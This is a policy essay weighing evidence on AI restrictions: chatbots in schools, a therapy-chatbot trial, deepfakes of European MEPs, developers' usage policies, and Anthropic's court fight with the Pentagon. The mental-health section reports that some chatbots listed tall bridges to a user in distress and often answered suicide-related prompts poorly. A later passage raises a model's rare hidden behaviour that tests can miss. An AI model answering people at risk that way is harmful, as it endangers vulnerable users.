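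KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a test they took without help. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as pupils without AI. Banning the ordinary chatbot would therefore have improved test results, while banning the tutor version would have made little difference. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have wrongly expected both groups to do better on the test than pupils without AI.

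Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for up to 30 months, comparing pupils who had started using AI with pupils who never did. The pupils chose their own chatbots. After six months of use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores on monthly exams taken without AI were 20% lower. Scores eventually fell by 18% on college entrance exams and 24% on high school entrance exams. The full loss took about two years to appear, so a short trial would miss most of it.

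These losses are startlingly large. Average monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put a typical pupil behind about 92% of pupils who had not started using AI. The study was not randomised, and pupils who were losing interest in school may have been more likely to take up AI. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, because data from ALEKS show a similar pattern. High-school pupils' time on its word problems fell by 31.3% over eleven quarters. FutureEd reports that students in supervised college placement tests answered about 80% of such problems correctly before ChatGPT and about 60% afterwards. Their results on graph problems, which are awkward to give to a chatbot, did not fall.

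The experiment at Middlebury suggests the opposite. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards, where the others averaged 56.3%. On a second test a week later, when nobody had AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that estimate is less certain. In standard deviations, the gains were 0.28 and 0.21. Some students with AI access broke the rules during the first test, though nobody did during the second. Leaving them out reduces the first gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identify them.

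Time spent on the work may explain much of the disagreement. At Middlebury, students with and without AI both worked for about 33 minutes on average, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. In China, pupils used AI mainly to finish sooner. About 81% of the AI users did their homework so fast and so well that they had probably handed it to a chatbot. When AI users spent as long on homework as pupils without AI, their exam scores suffered little.

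The way students used AI also seemed to matter at Middlebury. Most asked it to explain things, and they were still ahead of the group without AI a week later. Those who had it write for them had lost their advantage by then, but they were only 9% of AI users, or roughly seven students, so the comparison is weak on its own. Contractor and Reyes found six other experiments in which researchers steered learners towards better ways of using the same AI tool. In four of these, the steering raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations.

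A well-designed AI tutor may improve on human help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted messages that human tutors checked. Pupils who received this help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The trial was small and both companies sell educational technology, so other researchers should repeat it before schools rely on the result.

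### What this means for schools

The evidence from secondary schools supports keeping ordinary chatbots out of practice work when pupils would use them to avoid doing the work, but it doesn't support banning every AI tutor. A school that bans both loses a tool that seems at worst harmless in these trials, while pupils can still use the more harmful chatbots at home.

A rule about homework is also the hardest to enforce. Schools could instead have pupils write more of their graded essays in class, under supervision. That would stop chatbots from inflating marks, but it would not make pupils practise at home. The Chinese pupils already faced supervised exams that decided which high school or college they could attend, but most of those who used AI still seem to have outsourced their homework.

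None of these trials included primary-school children, the group that Norway and New York City have restricted most. On ALEKS, the time fifth graders spent on word problems did not detectably change after ChatGPT arrived, which may mean that ten-year-olds were not using chatbots for maths. If so, a ban at that age prevents little harm now but could keep a habit from forming, and it has little downside unless it also removes software that works.

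A school could ban chatbots for pupils and still give them worse lessons if its teachers rely too heavily on AI. "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", a draft paper described by FutureEd, reports a randomised experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of Turkish private schools. Sungu, one of its authors, thinks the teachers may have let AI produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own.

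### A trial of a therapy chatbot

Researchers at Dartmouth College built the chatbot Therabot to treat mental illness with established techniques. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, while the rest joined a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the sample as 106 people, which is the number who got the chatbot.

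News reports such as Landes's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* say that depression symptoms fell by up to 51%. That figure exaggerates the chatbot's effect because people on the waiting list improved too. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it, on a scale from 0 to 27. The difference of 3.5 points is still a substantial benefit, but some of it may come from people knowing they were getting treatment, which a comparison with a waiting list can't rule out. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist.

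Staff also read the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot. A company with a million users could not easily do the same. The trial therefore supports allowing a specialised chatbot under human supervision, but it is much weaker evidence for selling one without supervision.

General chatbots have had no such preparation. Heinz and colleagues warn that companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical symptoms (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025). In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested how language models responded to delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms. The models replied appropriately at most 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists. In one test, a user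 who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, and some chatbots listed them.

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots mostly handled the least and most dangerous questions as clinicians would, but were inconsistent on those in between. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and judged replies to written prompts without measuring whether real users got better or worse. Their findings are good reasons to require safeguards in general chatbots, but they cannot show how many people a ban would protect.

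Illinois's therapy law fits this evidence badly because it stops companies from selling a chatbot like Therabot as a therapist, however well it did in a trial, but leaves general chatbots available. Whether the law helps depends on what people do instead. Nearly 75% of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care*. Suppose a ban keeps 100 depressed people from using a similar product, and 20 find a therapist who helps as much, 40 turn to a general chatbot and 40 get no help. If the trial's result held in ordinary use, the last 40 would each be about 3.5 points worse off. The ban could still be worthwhile if the product sometimes made suicidal people worse, a harm too rare for a trial of 210 people to measure. Illinois could learn more by asking people on waiting lists for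 therapy what they use while they wait, and comparing their answers with those from a neighbouring state.

### Fifty members of the European Parliament

For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used Google's search tools to look for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs of women. They searched between 26 and 30 September 2026 and did not download any images. They found 50 MEPs depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

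"Associated with" covers much more than fake pictures, as the categories show. One MEP could fall into several of them.

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images that were online at the time | 8 |
| A page with the MEP's biography or portrait beside a link to an AI tool for making such images | 22 |
| Another live page about the MEP, source photographs, or a request for images | 11 |
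| A search result whose content the researchers could not find, and which may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result from a site that the authorities had removed | 26 |

All eight MEPs in the first row were women. Because the categories overlap, between 22 and 41 MEPs had live material of some kind, and the rest had only leftover search results. The audit covered only sites the researchers already knew and pages Google had indexed, so it could miss some images and would not find fakes in private chat groups.

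The researchers conclude that the EU's existing rules were not stopping the harm. They ran the search two months before the EU's nudification ban took effect, so their figures cannot show whether the ban works, but they do provide a baseline. If somebody repeats the search on the same sites and categories in September 2027, the number of live images and links to nudification tools will be more informative than the total of 50.

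### Sites abroad and models on home computers

Most of the 200 sites are small, and many operate from outside the EU. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, imposes its strongest duties only on very large platforms and search engines. Smaller sites mainly have to respond when somebody reports illegal content, so a victim has to find the picture first. The GDPR also prohibits sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, but regulators struggle to enforce it against anonymous owners abroad, on whom fines have little effect.

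Governments have more power over the companies such sites depend on. Authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June 2026, but Google searches for ten MEPs still returned CFAKE results nearly four months later. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result from a site once the authorities seize it. They would also require app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. This sort of pressure can work. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site of this kind, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it.

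Bans work much less well against open-weight models. Someone who has already downloaded an image model and an add-on file for digitally undressing people can use them without a website or payment company. Authorities can have these files removed from sharing sites, but not from people's computers, and police usually learn of a fake only once somebody shares it. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too, though even a clear law would not make that use easier to detect.

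Enforcement against websites and apps would mostly stop people who want something quick and easy. That could include many of the teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates, since few of them would set up a model themselves. Making such images without consent has almost no legitimate benefit, so a ban could be worthwhile even if it prevented only a fifth of cases. A ban on using AI for homework that pupils evaded as often would be harder to defend, because some of those who obeyed would lose real help.

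### Toys and weapons

The bans on chatbot toys are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Children who cannot have a chatbot toy might play with an ordinary toy instead, or they might talk to a chatbot on a parent's phone, which could be worse. Researchers could ask families in New York about this before the state's ban begins in February 2027, and again a year later.

Weapons are even harder to study. Armies could compare mistakes by soldiers and machines in exercises, but they rarely publish such figures. A ban on autonomous weapons would also matter most in a war, when governments have the strongest reasons to break it. Nuclear launch cannot be trialled at all. Governments will have to decide based on the arguments and what they know about how people and machines fail elsewhere.

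## Who sets the limits: developers, customers or governments

Nearly all chatbot users have agreed to a developer's acceptable use policy, but few ever encounter a law on AI. Customers who use Anthropic's service accept its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a contract that includes the policy. Businesses that build products on a developer's model accept similar rules. Developers of open-weight models usually put their restrictions in the copyright licence.

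Suppose a restaurant owner asks a chatbot for 500 fake reviews of his restaurant. The model may refuse, because developers train their models to turn down requests that break the developer's usage policy. If it complies, monitoring software may flag the conversation, and staff may warn him, limit his use or close his account. He could open another account, which would break the policy again, or download an open-weight model whose developer cannot see what he does with it. The developer cannot fine him, and a rival restaurant normally cannot sue him for breaking his contract with the developer, because it is not a party to that contract.

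Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that an acceptable use policy restricts the user, while separate rules about model behaviour restrict the model. A model may therefore refuse a request the policy allows, or help with one the policy forbids.

### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers of general-purpose models as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but only 8 mentioned medical advice and 7 mentioned weapons. Anthropic's policy had 69 restrictions, OpenAI's had 46, and the policy of Reka, a small start-up, had 15.

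Klyman counted a restriction only if a policy stated it explicitly. The other 23 developers may still have prohibited making weapons, since a general ban on illegal activity would cover someone building a bomb at home. But such a ban would not cover a licensed arms manufacturer, so the omission could matter.

Developers alone decided which uses were acceptable and rarely explained how they enforced their decisions. Some also used their policies to keep competitors from using their models. Governments can also dictate what these policies contain. Chinese guidance from February 2024 listed 31 risks that developers had to prohibit, including subverting state power. The EU AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies but did not specify which uses to forbid.

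### Three developers compared

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and OpenAI's policy as revised in October 2025.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Bans false or misleading information about people, events, elections and health | Bans deceit, impersonation and election interference | Bans several kinds of misleading claim made in order to deceive |
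| Medical advice | A qualified person must review personal advice, and the patient must know that AI was used | Personal advice that requires a licence needs a licensed professional's involvement | Requires human supervision of automated healthcare decisions that could damage people's rights |
| Weapons | Bans designing, making, testing or operating them | Bans developing, buying or using them | Has no separate clause, though bans on violence and illegal activity cover some cases |
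| Political campaigning | Allowed if it is not deceptive | Banned | Allowed if it is not deceptive |

All three developers' policies now address medicine, and two ban work on weapons outright. But OpenAI's policy differs from the other two on whether a candidate can get help writing an honest leaflet. Google also allows itself to make exceptions when it judges that the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

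### Anthropic's policy in detail

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026 and has three parts. The first contains 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to every user. They cover attacks on computer systems and critical infrastructure, weapons, violence, child abuse, surveillance, fraud and sexually explicit content, among other things.

Some of the prohibitions in Anthropic's usage policy go well beyond EU law. A judge may not ask Claude even to suggest a sentence, whereas the EU allows AI that assists judges if it meets the conditions for high-risk systems. The policy also bans systems or techniques for inferring people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, while the EU's ban applies only in workplaces and schools. An autistic man who asks Claude what a friend was feeling in a video is acting lawfully in the EU but may be breaking Anthropic's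 policy. He could argue that asking one question does not amount to building or supporting a technique.

The second part sets conditions for high-risk uses. It names 11 areas, such as medicine, credit, housing and employment, in which Claude may make recommendations about a particular person. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it first, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Some decisions wholly in the applicant's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full, don't need review.

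Anthropic's conditions do not always match the EU's. The EU would class software that marks an ordinary history essay as high-risk, but Anthropic's conditions apply only to marking that determines things like admission, graduation or a professional qualification. Anthropic's conditions are stricter than the EU's about therapy. They cover mental health treatment, so a therapist would have to review a chatbot's advice before the patient saw it, which is hardly practical in a live conversation. General information about sleep or stress is exempt, so Anthropic faces much the same doubtful cases as Illinois.

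Separate conditions apply when Claude controls equipment that could hurt someone, such as a vehicle, a factory press or a drug pump. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it. Limits on speed or dose must be built into the equipment or a separate controller, so that they hold whatever the model does.

Under the additional guidelines in the third part, chatbots that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI, products for children must follow extra rules, and anyone who sets up an agent is responsible for what it does.

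Anthropic prohibits some uses for every user, but it can agree on different restrictions with a government customer if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the risks.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, describes most of its changes as clarifications. The company had found state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and sham news sites. It had also seen new kinds of misuse in surveillance and weapons development.

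The old policy already banned the fake accounts and news sites, but in several sections. The new one combines these rules and names more methods, such as setting up websites that appear independent so that search engines and AI systems repeat a false claim. Anthropic also added the rules on physical equipment and a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) explains that the company is studying whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and that the ban does not cover ordinary frustration or research. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, considers this ban the least important change for companies that build products on Claude.

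A change to the enforcement clause could matter more to them. According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned that a customer had broken the policy, and now it may act if it suspects a violation. It also added warnings and limits to the list of penalties. Acting on suspicion can stop a fraud sooner, but an honest company whose product runs on Claude could lose access to it because of a false alarm.

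Anthropic relaxed other rules. As Rijo notes, it dropped the 2025 version's ban on using personal data to target individual voters. A campaign can now have Claude write to a retired nurse about hospitals and to her neighbour about petrol prices, if the messages are honest and the campaign obtained the data lawfully. Campaigns have long done this by hand, but Claude could do it for millions of voters. The messages could also be accurate but one-sided, a kind of influence that the EU's ban on manipulation mostly doesn't cover.

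The 2025 version also treated automatically generated content for publication, including journalism, as high-risk. It required publishers to have a person review the content and to disclose the use of AI. The current policy has neither requirement, so a newspaper could publish Claude's football reports without anyone reading them first. The policy still bans false information but no longer requires anyone to check for it before publication.

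Anthropic did not need anyone else's approval to make either change. It may gain from both, because campaigns and publishers are potential customers, but that does not show that money was its motive.

### The Pentagon asks for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. The rules for this version allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

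Anthropic could enforce those two limits only through the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

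The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

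The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies had up to six months to replace Claude. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed within days, under two different laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also objected that the company had criticised the Pentagon in the press during the talks. In a later court statement, he said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits.

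The memo also mentioned an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

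### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under each law had to go to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

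| Question | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk does the law cover? | An adversary sabotaging or subverting a system | Any person manipulating a product so as to deny its use |
| Did Anthropic pose that risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, a later chance to respond was enough |

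The different definitions explain part of the disagreement. The Washington majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. It accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not intervene in a running model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

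This reasoning could apply to any developer, not only Anthropic. Every developer shapes its models through training, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. The Pentagon's worry about hidden behaviour has some basis, because tests can miss something a model does very rarely. But a supplier that accepted every contract term could also hide something in its model.

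Henderson would have limited the law to deceptive or subversive acts, so it would not cover a company that openly states its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Hegseth's announcement had complained about both Anthropic's terms of service and its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin noted that Hegseth had talked of forcing Anthropic to supply Claude only days before declaring the company a danger. Michael had also told Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it does not easily explain an order for contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin reviewed that order, whereas the Washington court reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's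 own supply chain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample. The Washington designation stands for now.

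Congress could settle this question for future cases. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would prohibit designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. If Congress amended only one of the two laws that allow such designations, the Pentagon could still use the other.

### Who may rule out a lawful use?

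The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control of the armed forces. Voters elect the president, Congress makes the laws, and officers answer to both. If a company could rule out an operation that the law allows, it would have power over national defence without that accountability. Commanders also need to know before a battle that their tools will work. They had good reason to object if Anthropic really did want them to call for permission during an operation.

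The Pentagon also denied wanting the two uses that Anthropic prohibited. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If that was true, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting Anthropic's terms, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.

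Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to decide which uses it would sell its product for, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin also held that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier. Both sides therefore agreed that they could end their business relationship, and the lawsuits were about whether the government could do more than that.

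Anthropic's two restrictions rest on different kinds of argument. A developer that has tested its model is well placed to say that it is too unreliable to select targets, much as an aircraft maker can say how much weight a wing will bear. That objection would no longer apply if the model became reliable enough, but people who oppose autonomous weapons over dignity or accountability would still object.

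On surveillance, Anthropic knows how easily Claude could combine scattered records into a profile of someone, but it has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. Its best argument is that the law is out of date. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A rule allowing this seemed tolerable when analysts had to go through the data by hand, but may not be when a model can do it for everyone. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon's lawyers would often be the first to decide what the law allows, and people might never learn they were under surveillance, which would leave them unable to challenge it in court.

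Congress has a better claim than either side to decide how the government may watch its citizens. Until it acts, the choice is between a restriction that a private company wrote and no specific restriction. A temporary contract limit seems defensible, but the government must remain free to buy elsewhere.

### Knowledge, speed and accountability

Developers hold the records, so they learn about misuse before almost anyone else, and they can respond quickly. Anthropic described the fake news networks in September 2026 and had new rules in force by 12 November. The EU took far longer to ban nudification. This comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, because its old policy already prohibited the networks and closing an account requires less evidence than imposing a fine.

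A company can loosen its rules just as quickly. New York's legislators had to debate and vote on their toy ban in public, and the European Commission is consulting the public on its nudification guidelines. Anthropic gave five weeks' notice of rules it had already written. It says it considered customer feedback, but voters who dislike receiving personalised campaign messages are probably not customers.

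Commercial interest can make a policy stricter as well as looser. Anthropic's rules against platform abuse forbid anyone to train an AI model on Claude's output without permission, which protects the company from competitors as well as from misuse. Refusing the Pentagon, however, risked a lot of money. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries. The refusal is therefore hard to explain as a simple attempt to make money, although a reputation for principle can also attract customers and staff.

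Customers set limits too, and they often know things the developer cannot. A hospital knows which patients are too ill to use a chatbot alone, and a school knows which pupils can already write. Both can add their own rules, and if they find a developer's terms too strict, they can buy from someone else. The Pentagon could also switch suppliers, but as part of a government it could try to punish the developer for refusing to relax its terms. Several technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court because they feared the government could punish their members too.

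### Changing supplier

A developer's restriction prevents a use only if the customer cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo described in Lin's ruling. He was criticising a rival that had just won the business, so his remark is weak evidence about the safeguards.

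If the new supplier allows a use that Anthropic refused, the refusal does not protect the people whom that use would harm. They could be worse off if the replacement model makes more mistakes. The refusal may still have helped by making the dispute public and giving Congress a reason to act. It could also have protected people directly if every other capable developer had refused too. But an agreement among competitors to turn away a customer might break competition law, and the Pentagon could still run an open-weight model.

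The ease of switching matters less for ordinary misuse. A propaganda office that loses its Claude accounts can move to an open-weight model, but it has to set the model up, and its propaganda may be less convincing. A developer's policy therefore works best against people who, unlike the Pentagon, lack the money or skill to find a substitute.

A law could bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. If Congress prohibited a particular kind of surveillance, an agency could not make it legal by changing suppliers, and an agency that did it anyway would be breaking the law rather than a contract. Congress would be slower than a developer to notice that a new model had made such surveillance possible, so requiring developers to report these capabilities to Congress before selling the model to the government would help.
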